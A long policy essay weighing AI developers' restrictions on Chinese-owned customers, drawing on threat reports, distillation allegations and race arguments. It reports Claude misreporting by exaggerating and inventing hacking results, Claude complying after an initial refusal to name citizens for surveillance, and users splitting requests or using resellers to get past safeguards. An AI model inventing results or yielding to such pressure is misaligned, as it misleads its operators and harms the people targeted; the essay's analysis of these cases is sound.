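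In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo argues that American policy has blocked an international AI safety regime, because no rules for advanced AI can work worldwide without Chinese companies and the Chinese government. He says US blacklists make it harder for Chinese organisations to attend AI conferences, and he wants Chinese developers admitted to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Triolo mainly criticises chip controls, but restrictions on models can also affect researchers. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles* that Anthropic withdrew part of its plan for enforcing limits on Fable 5 in June 2026, after AI researchers around the world protested.

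The best answer to Triolo comes from Bucknall and colleagues, who favour cooperation but warn that joint safety work could advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let someone plant a hidden flaw in shared software. Some safety techniques also make models more useful, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Tests for biological or nuclear weapons knowledge can reveal what a government knows about those weapons. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on shared protocols and on ways to verify what an AI developer is doing more suitable for cooperation. Supporters of restriction can therefore sell less and still share some safety research.

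The fragmentation argument works only if a restriction reduces the exchange of useful safety knowledge, and if Chinese developers would have used that knowledge. A payroll office that loses its Claude account has no safety research to share. A safety team at a Chinese company is a harder case, because the ownership rule stops it from buying access to study Claude's behaviour. It can still read what Anthropic publishes. The argument is much stronger against rules that exclude people from research venues, as the NeurIPS conference found in 2026.

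### Provoking a race

In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel threatened and respond in kind, leaving both less safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the United States risks creating a security dilemma over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

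Their paper describes three dangers of a race to AGI. The United States might lose. The race might start a war, for instance because one side fears that its nuclear deterrent will soon be useless. Developers might also cut corners on safety and lose control of AI, which would harm the winner as well as the loser. They don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, so they want Washington to avoid provoking it.

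Restricting access could be one such provocation. As Triolo points out, Amodei himself warned in 2017 that rivalry with China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when American politicians think of AI as an arms race, they put off or weaken specific safety rules while still professing support for responsible AI.

A large lead may itself be dangerous. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), the education writer Stefan Bauschard suggests that an overwhelming American advantage "could look like a closing window" to China. Chinese leaders who thought they were about to fall permanently behind might attack American AI projects or move against Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. If so, the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for would give Beijing a reason to act quickly, even as it gave American developers time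 for testing.

The argument depends on exclusion making Chinese leaders or developers hurry more than they otherwise would. Some of the critics' own evidence counts against this. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that China is not in an all-out sprint towards AGI, citing its refusal of the H200 and its rule that public-facing models must pass a security assessment before release. When they wrote, the first major chip controls were more than three years old. If they are right, those controls had not provoked the race that critics fear, though tighter ones still might. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race is among mostly American companies. Those companies would compete whether or not a Chinese-owned office in Singapore could use Claude.

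Amodei replies that developers in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese projects allows. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the country should lead in, and by how much. A longer lead might let Anthropic spend more time on testing but also persuade a Chinese laboratory to spend less. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but banning a few commercial customers probably contributes little to either.

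### Beijing's objections

The Chinese government first responded publicly to the ownership rule the next day, when a reporter asked about it at a Foreign Ministry briefing. The spokesman Guo Jiakun said that he wasn't familiar with the specifics, and added that China opposed turning trade and technology into a political weapon (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 5, 2025*, 2025).

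Guo responded much more sharply a year later, when Amodei had just published an essay calling for continued restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Guo warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Press briefings are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but the contrast fits the idea that chip controls and talk of Chinese danger provoke Beijing more than one company's customer policy does.

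Chinese officials also make a general case for openness. In his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, published as *Full text* (2026), President Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He also called for keeping AI under human control and for measures to "forestall loss of control", presenting openness and safety as compatible. The day before the speech, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian rejected ideological dividing lines and technological blockades (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026).

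Chinese researchers have raised concerns about American power. Responding to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, warned in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026) that the breakthrough and the concentration of power in a few technology companies might intensify geopolitical competition. A research centre at Fudan University observed in *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) that Washington was tightening access to chips while promoting exports of complete American AI systems, including their security standards. On that reading, the United States is deciding who may depend on it, only partly for reasons of safety.

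In August 2026, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV made a more specific demand, calling on all parties to jointly draw a line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). This is a fair challenge to Anthropic, whose reasons for the ownership rule included commercial competition.

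Beijing has an obvious interest in its companies getting American technology and in developing countries seeing China as the more generous partner. It also blocks ChatGPT in China. Neither Xi nor the two spokesmen addressed Anthropic's central claim, that Chinese authorities can compel a company to help an intelligence service.

Restrictions may also make it harder to cooperate on safety. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. Some cooperation has been possible so far. In November 2024, two years after the first major chip controls, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. They agreed to hold talks on AI after a summit in May 2026, as PBS reported. To show that restrictions block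 cooperation, critics would need evidence that Beijing would have agreed to more without them.

### Judging people by passport or owner

Some restrictions also seem unfair to the people they exclude. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the June directive applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's staff. A Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic would have lost access to the model she worked on because of her citizenship, regardless of her conduct or how long she had lived in San Francisco.

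The objection that restriction is unfair becomes a safety argument if the excluded people were doing work that made models safer. Otherwise, like the complicity argument for restriction, it can hold whatever the consequences are. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that people born abroad make up as much as 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories. A ban on foreign nationals would therefore cause large disruption, though Graylin and Rosenwasser go too far in concluding that it locks out most of these laboratories' engineers, since some people born abroad have become American citizens.

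Supporters can reply that an emergency sometimes justifies a crude rule. In discussing the directive, Lawfare noted that the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the company disputed. If the safeguards reliably blocked dangerous requests, the user's nationality would matter much less. The Commerce Department's letter easing the restrictions on Mythos 5 exempted named organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, Tech Policy Press reported. The department was evidently willing to accept a rule based on employer rather than nationality.

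Refusing a company because of its owner is less troubling than refusing a person because of nationality. A company is not a citizen, and Anthropic does not claim that the Singapore payroll staff have done anything wrong. But Anthropic's rule treats every Chinese parent company alike. In 2025, China's commerce ministry called a US export rule an abuse of export controls because it covers subsidiaries at least 50% owned by a blacklisted company (Xinhua, *China urges US to cease its unreasonable suppression of Chinese firms*, 2025). The US government must blacklist a parent before that rule applies to its subsidiaries, whereas Anthropic's rule depends only on where the parent has its headquarters.

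The ownership rule is therefore fair only if ownership predicts the danger well and Anthropic cannot identify risky customers by how they use Claude. If either condition fails, refusing the payroll office is much harder to justify.

### The disputed facts

Supporters and opponents of restriction disagree partly about values, such as how much unfairness to accept for the sake of security. They also disagree about six questions of fact:

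1. Do blocks keep out users who work for authoritarian states, or mainly customers who follow the rules?
2. How much does access to American models speed up Chinese laboratories, and does losing it push them to build better models of their own?
3. Would American developers and governments use a longer lead for testing and for an agreement with Beijing, or would both sides hurry?
4. How many of the people and companies that lose access move to another provider, and which providers do they choose?
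5. Do those providers have weaker safeguards, and would anyone there notice serious misuse?
6. Do restrictions reduce the safety knowledge that American and Chinese researchers share?

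## Whether blocks keep state-linked users out

Despite their regional blocks, OpenAI and Anthropic have both found users who appear to work for China, Russia or North Korea, and Anthropic has also found some who appear to work for Iran. Most of the public evidence comes from threat reports, in which developers describe accounts they have closed for misuse. Developers choose the most striking cases, so the reports show what some state-linked users did but not how many there are.

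### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign in mid-September 2025, less than two weeks after it announced the ownership rule. The hackers had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, such as examining networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. The hackers chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

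Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful attacks. It found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check what it told them. They relied mostly on freely available hacking tools. Woodward and Rogoyski cite independent analysts who thought the novelty lay in the coordination and volume of the attacks. Claude seems to have let the group attempt more break-ins with fewer people, without making the group much better at any single break-in.

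Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, closing accounts as it found them and notifying victims. By then the hackers had broken into some networks, and they may have passed their access to other teams.

### Later cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company closed between December 2025 and August 2026. One belonged to a Russian-speaking group whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments link to Russian foreign intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian government bodies, European defence and diplomatic institutions, and drone manufacturers. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote the malware when they did. The group stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African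 government authority. Microsoft had described some of the same activity in July 2026, which partly corroborates Anthropic's account.

Several other cases involve surveillance by Chinese officials or their contractors. A local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then turned the procedure into a manual for its staff. A user with links to a police academy asked for a report on people who might cause unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it named ten private citizens for measures such as close monitoring and coercive questioning. Another user, who knew no Arabic, had Claude write messages in Syrian dialect to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that this person was a contractor for Chinese state security.

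Two Iranian units associated with paramilitary and domestic security agencies used 16 Claude accounts between them. One unit analysed 155,216 tweets and singled out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other had Claude write a browser extension that secretly collected the identities of social media users.

Anthropic also found that a China-based researcher with links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences had used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan.

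Much of the propaganda work reached few people. Staff and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to write and edit articles, and one Telegram post that Anthropic traced had about 2,000 views. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached more people because a local radio station broadcast its material every day. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a comparable case, in which accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, used ChatGPT to write posts for Rybar's own channels and comments for accounts that did not disclose any connection to it.

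The North Korean cases mostly concern job fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a North Korean scheme to get jobs under false pretences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a similar scheme, in which accounts used ChatGPT to prepare applications for remote technology jobs. OpenAI could not determine where the applicants were, but suspected that some were contractors inside the United States. If so, a location-based rule would not have excluded them.

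### How much the models added

To judge a restriction, one has to compare the American model with the best substitute the user could get. A Chinese police analyst who loses Claude still has DeepSeek and Qwen, which can presumably summarise Chinese social media posts well enough. Anthropic's term "uplift" doesn't cover this comparison, because it means the extra harm someone can do with AI compared with not using it, judged by speed, scale and depth.

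Much of the documented help was routine. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that hackers were mostly adding AI to methods they already had, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Alleged China-linked groups used it to write phishing messages and fix malware aimed at Taiwan's semiconductor industry. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI to make offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This figure reflects what people asked for and does not measure whether their tools were better than those they would otherwise have used.

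Routine tasks can have a large combined effect when a bureaucracy automates them. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious affairs intelligence unit whose work once needed many teams of analysts. With an AI assistant, a single office could produce thousands of investigations a month, including files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups and Falun Gong. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries who could supply European goods despite trade controls, through requests that each looked like ordinary office work. In both cases the harm came from the volume or purpose of the work rather than its difficulty, so a somewhat weaker model might have done nearly as well.

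The clearest uplift was in hacking. A Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, which included two undergraduates, ran Claude continuously to search for unknown flaws in security products. One of its automated processes produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. This research used to need scarce specialists, and model quality probably matters more for it than for summarising newspapers. Anthropic did not identify a government sponsor, although the group also collected material that matched Chinese intelligence priorities. States were not the only ones to benefit, since criminals and a lone French-speaking political activist used similar automated methods.

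### What the block contributed

Every user in these cases who was in China had got past an existing block. The ownership rule would probably not have stopped them either, because it works against companies that sign contracts in their own names, and a state hacker can give a false name. Anthropic's report on the 2025 campaign does not explain how the hackers got their accounts.

Threat reports can cover only the people who got in, so they don't show whether the block kept others out. The reports would look much the same whether the block had turned away nine state-linked users for every one who got in or none at all.

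Blocks on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea do not cover other governments that misuse AI. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that one influence operation was linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The operation used about 300 fake social media accounts and prepared testimony for the UN Human Rights Council under the name of a Sudanese human rights group. In another case, a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that took different political sides, probably depending on who was paying. A government could hire such an agency without opening its own account with an AI provider.

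The regional rule did make a difference when Anthropic could not tell from the requests whether a project was harmful. In May 2026 the company closed the accounts of researchers who were using Claude to study and redesign venoms and toxins for state-supported programmes. The research might have led to painkillers or poisons, and Anthropic had designed its biological filter to allow most work of this kind. It closed the accounts because the researchers were in unsupported regions, so it did not have to decide whether they meant harm.

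These cases support the premise that a developer often can't tell dangerous work from harmless work by reading the requests. Anthropic relied on this premise when it announced the ownership rule but didn't argue for it. The cases also show how much harmless work such a rule excludes. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

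### Exclusion compared with monitoring

A developer can watch, ban and report only the people who use its systems. OpenAI relies on these measures more than Anthropic does. It accepts some Chinese-owned customers in places where it can enforce its safeguards and look for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the Financial Times, as quoted in The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*.

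A ChatGPT account tied to Chinese law enforcement, which OpenAI described in February 2026, is the best example of what monitoring can reveal. According to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations*, the user asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but the campaign went ahead, and the user later asked it to edit a report on the campaign. From such status reports, OpenAI learned of an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts on more than 300 platforms.

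ChatGPT's refusal did not prevent the campaign, and banning the user probably would not have either. But OpenAI would have known nothing about the operation if the user had never reached ChatGPT. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group of accounts whose users asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, revealing how they tried to avoid exposure.

One developer's findings can also help others. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an influence operation in Kenya. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says that details published by Anthropic helped the company link another influence operation to one OpenAI had shut down. Because people move between models, each developer may see only part of what they are doing.

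Monitoring occasionally covers people who did not choose to use an American model. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been passing some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them, partly to collect answers for training. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi when they uploaded surveillance records about one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An Anthropic investigator could therefore learn something about Chinese surveillance that an effective block would have hidden.

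Supporters of exclusion can reply that monitoring often catches misuse too late. The hackers in the 2025 campaign had entered several networks before Anthropic stopped them. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a platform that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but the finished platform runs on local equipment with other AI models, so the closure did not affect it.

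Monitoring also misses people, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many. Anthropic acknowledges that in one Chinese surveillance case Claude complied across many sessions before anyone intervened. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the same person asked for smaller pieces of the work. The companies count only the accounts they catch, so a fall in bans could mean that there is less misuse or that the remaining users have become better at hiding.

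The choice between blocking and monitoring matters less for spies than for companies. A spy who has to lie about location under Anthropic's rules would still have to lie about purpose under OpenAI's. If developers sold to more Chinese-owned companies, they would therefore see what ordinary engineers do with their models, but might find few additional spies. Anthropic uses both methods, since it monitors users who get past its block.

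The block does change how easily Anthropic can see what those people are doing. Some of them buy access from unauthorised resellers, and one reseller account in Anthropic's 2026 report served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Others use stolen credentials, which make their activity look like the legitimate owner's. If Ant's Singapore office could buy Claude openly, Anthropic would at least know whose requests it was reading. But reseller networks also have recognisable patterns, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts in Chinese reseller networks before it knows what any particular customer was doing. No public evidence shows which effect is larger.

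### Chinese companies that kept access

The Financial Times investigation of July 2026 found that large Chinese companies were still using Claude. Ant's employees reached their corporate accounts through the company's internal network, according to an extract in OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Five ByteDance employees said their company did not facilitate access to Claude but had begun that year to reimburse engineers for personal subscriptions. These practices broke Anthropic's terms but apparently not American or Chinese law, the Free Press Journal reported. Anthropic replied that it was continually improving its detection and was banning accounts that broke its rules.

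Staff at both companies used Claude even though they could have used Chinese models without any risk of losing access, and ByteDance makes its own. This suggests that they thought Claude was better, at least for some work. The findings are not evidence of spying, since ByteDance's engineers may have wanted help with ordinary programming.

A second Financial Times investigation that month covered sales that the suppliers had approved. OpenAI and Google confirmed that they sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms that the US government accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba calls its inclusion arbitrary and has asked an American court to remove it. The Next Web explains that the sales were legal because American rules then blocked direct access to only a few frontier models, including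 GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos, and did not forbid Chinese-owned firms abroad from buying others.

These sales did not breach either supplier's policy, but they limit what Anthropic's rule can achieve, because the models OpenAI and Google sell may be nearly as good as Claude. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the government to bar Chinese firms from the most advanced models, wherever they log in. That would hold suppliers to the same rule, but customers could still disguise who they are.

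In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API access for Alibaba-linked users because it suspected distillation, and reported them to the US government. Supporters of monitoring can point out that OpenAI noticed the activity, but Alibaba may already have collected many useful answers by then. The public learned of the suspension only after the Financial Times contacted OpenAI, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often such cases occur.

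### What a leaky block can still do

A block that state-linked users can get around may still make them spend time and money, limit how much they use a model, or keep them from using the strongest models. There is some evidence on each of these effects, most of it weak.

Blocks can delay users only briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic closed accounts connected with a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported regions access to American models. Some of the scientists had links to military institutions. The operator was back within days and changed the service so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. This was a single determined operator, and less committed people may give up after losing an account. Anthropic has not published figures on how many users return.

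Price may not be much of an obstacle either. Some resellers advertise Claude at a discount, which they can afford if they use stolen credentials. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called cheap access to Claude, but sent its customers' questions to a different model and stole the customers' account details. An intelligence service that bought from such a seller could not be sure which model had answered or who else had read its questions. This uncertainty might deter a careful organisation more than a high price would.

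Limits on scale probably affect ordinary companies most. ByteDance can reimburse individual engineers, but it would have trouble building a product for millions of people on personal subscriptions that Anthropic may cancel at any time. A small espionage team, however, may need only a few accounts. Large users also sometimes get around these limits. Chinese laboratories, for example, used thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation.

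The block also seems to end lawful business use sooner than covert use. The American banks that withdrew Claude from their Hong Kong staff did so to respect Anthropic's terms. Alibaba told its employees to stop using Claude Code and delete Claude models after reports that the program contained hidden code that could identify users in China. An Anthropic employee called the code an experiment from March to prevent account abuse, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*. Yet Anthropic attributes its largest distillation campaign, which it dates to between May and July 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. If both reports are right, Alibaba's ordinary programmers lost Claude at about the time its AI researchers were using it most heavily.

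Shutting out lawful customers helps if the main worry is that Beijing will one day compel them to cooperate, or that they will use Claude to compete with American firms. It does little against people who already work for the state. Against those people, extra safeguards on the strongest models may matter more than blocking by location. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Mythos is not available to the general public, and Fable has stricter filters for hacking and biology than earlier models. In the report's bird flu case, the researcher got past the regional block, but Anthropic's biological filters confined the work to its weakest models, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical.

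This is encouraging for safeguards that depend on what a user asks for. But Fable came out partway through the period, so people had less time to misuse it, and Anthropic may have missed some who did. This is also little evidence for or against the ownership rule, because a filter on dangerous biology works the same way whether the user is in Shanghai or Chicago.

Better evidence on whether blocks work would be fairly easy to collect. Developers could hire testers to pose as excluded customers, then publish how many opened accounts and how long they kept them. They could also report how often banned operators return, and whether those who return use the models less than before. Evidence from hacked networks might show whether state groups switch to weaker models after losing their accounts, and whether fewer of their attacks then succeed. If most operators came back within a week and used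 the models as much as before, the block would be doing little to reduce misuse.

OpenAI and Google could also test whether ownership predicts misuse, because they serve the customers that Anthropic turns away. They could compare the share of Chinese-owned companies in Singapore that they have suspended for spying, surveillance, weapons work or distillation with the share of similar companies under other ownership. A much higher rate among the Chinese-owned companies would support Anthropic's rule. Similar rates would weaken the case for it, but not conclusively, since companies that intend to misuse a model are the most likely to hide who owns them.

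## How much access to American models speeds up Chinese laboratories

Anthropic argues that distillation has done much to keep Chinese models close to American ones. If so, cutting Chinese laboratories off from American models could add months to the American lead. If Chinese progress comes mostly from other sources, American developers lose some customers and gain little time by restricting access.

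### How distillation works

In the simplest form of distillation, a laboratory sends a long list of prompts, such as programming problems, to a stronger model and saves the answers. It then adjusts its own model's weights until that model tends to produce similar answers. The model usually also improves on other problems of the same kind. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that developers can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. Many developers use the technique with permission, often to make smaller versions of their own models.

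Distillation saves computing power. Developers at the frontier have no better model to copy, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever worked. Much of the computation goes to failed attempts. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now devote more than half their computing resources to such methods, up from 5% in early 2024. A laboratory that collects the successful solutions can skip much of the search, especially if it also gets the model's step-by-step reasoning. In one test, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small model's mathematics score rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

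A laboratory can also use the stronger model to write problems for reinforcement learning and to score its own model's attempts at them. A program can check a sum, but scoring an essay takes judgement. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that the grades could guide training. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. A model trained on such tasks and grades does more than imitate Claude's answers, so it could in principle surpass Claude at some of the tasks.

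Abilities that the stronger model never displays are much harder to copy. Two government bodies that test models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 and leading American models could exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The American models averaged 76.2% and gained full control of the target in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and never gained it. The testers had switched off the American models' filters, which normally block advanced hacking requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's public answers, which would contain little advanced hacking.

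That explanation is plausible, but a shortage of chips could also leave Kimi weak at the hardest tasks. Anthropic's own experiments are partly evidence against the explanation. The company says a distilled model can become more useful for hacking or biological weapons even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. It has published this conclusion but not the details.

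### The allegations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic linked the accounts to the laboratories using internet addresses, request data and infrastructure, and sometimes checked with other companies that had seen the same users. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's request data to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

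This evidence is fairly detailed, although only Anthropic has the records. The total depends on which requests Anthropic judged to be distillation, which can be hard to tell because resellers mix laboratories' requests with other customers'. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google had reported similar campaigns, and that all three companies considered them breaches of their terms of service. That makes them breaches of contract, and the use of false accounts may also break other laws.

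Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter dated 10 June. It accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Reuters' account in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reported that Anthropic wanted the government's help because export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. In September, Anthropic put Alibaba's total for May to July at more than 151 million exchanges. The two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. Anthropic also attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same three months, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

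Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. China's commerce ministry said that American officials' allegations of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that Americans are treating a widely accepted technique as intellectual property theft. Distillation is a common technique, but that does not answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

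The US government goes further than Anthropic. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. The advisory offers little public evidence for such a strong claim, and some of its details cannot be right as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the advisory does not say so.

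The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a laboratory learned. A coding agent may send dozens of requests to finish one task, so 151 million exchanges could amount to far fewer tasks. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report were less than a fifth of the number of examples in its own small-model test. They are unlikely to explain most of what DeepSeek's models could do, unless the company also collected many more exchanges that Anthropic missed or that came from other American models.

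*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model a very good start in learning to reason. But it argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing access would not slow the laboratories substantially. Anthropic replies that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories had collected.

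### Six months or more

To estimate the total effect, researchers first need to know how far behind Chinese models are. The research group Epoch AI measures how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores on its index, which combines many tests. The lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Other estimates are similar. However, Epoch dates models by their public release, and American developers often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis suggests adding about two months to account for this.

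ChinaTalk's headline estimate, which leaves out those two months, is that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The estimate draws on a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which has three steps:

1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese laboratories rent abroad.
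2. Going by how capabilities have improved with computing power in the past, a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Experiments such as those DeepSeek ran when it distilled R1 suggest that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measured. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* expresses the same result by comparing distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This makes sense if each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months, and the 6.5 months from distillation equal two doublings, or four times the computing power.

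This result depends heavily on the assumed American advantage in computing power. If the advantage were eightfold, the predicted lead would be a little under 10 months, leaving only about three months for distillation to explain. If it were 32-fold, the predicted lead would be about 16 months. Nobody outside the companies knows the exact ratio, and the result also depends on how much of its computing power each laboratory uses for training rather than for serving customers.

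The third step is the weakest, and ChinaTalk describes the evidence behind it as useful but scarce. A small model can learn a great deal from a much stronger one, but we can't infer from this how much Moonshot's best model gains from a Claude model that is only months ahead. The close match with Epoch's measurement offers limited reassurance, because the calculation attributes all the time Chinese laboratories gain to distillation. If their engineers also gain time by reading American papers or using their chips more efficiently, then either distillation saves them less than 6.5 months or the lead predicted from computing power must be longer than 13 months.

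Saif Khan, a former American official who helped design the export controls, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. That agrees with IFP, but the two may not be independent, since Khan's think tank is affiliated with IFP, according to ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*. Six months is a reasonable estimate of the time distillation saves Chinese laboratories, though the true figure could easily be three months or a year.

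### What a ban on customers can reach

Even if distillation saves Chinese laboratories six months, refusing Chinese customers would not add six months to the American lead, because Anthropic was already refusing them during every distillation campaign it has reported. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax ran its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious connection to it, and SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The ownership rule does little to block such routes.

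Technical defences may matter more than restrictions based on who owns an account, since they apply to any suspicious account. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use automated detectors to spot attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports that, according to Anthropic, early evidence suggests a fall of 90 to 99% in the data distillers collect. When OpenAI hired testers to recover hidden reasoning, their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%.

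Defences against distillation may not last, as Anthropic acknowledges. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training other models on these reconstructions improved them dramatically. Coding is especially hard to protect, because a developer can see which files Claude edits and which tests it runs, and can check whether the resulting code works. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation more expensive and less effective.

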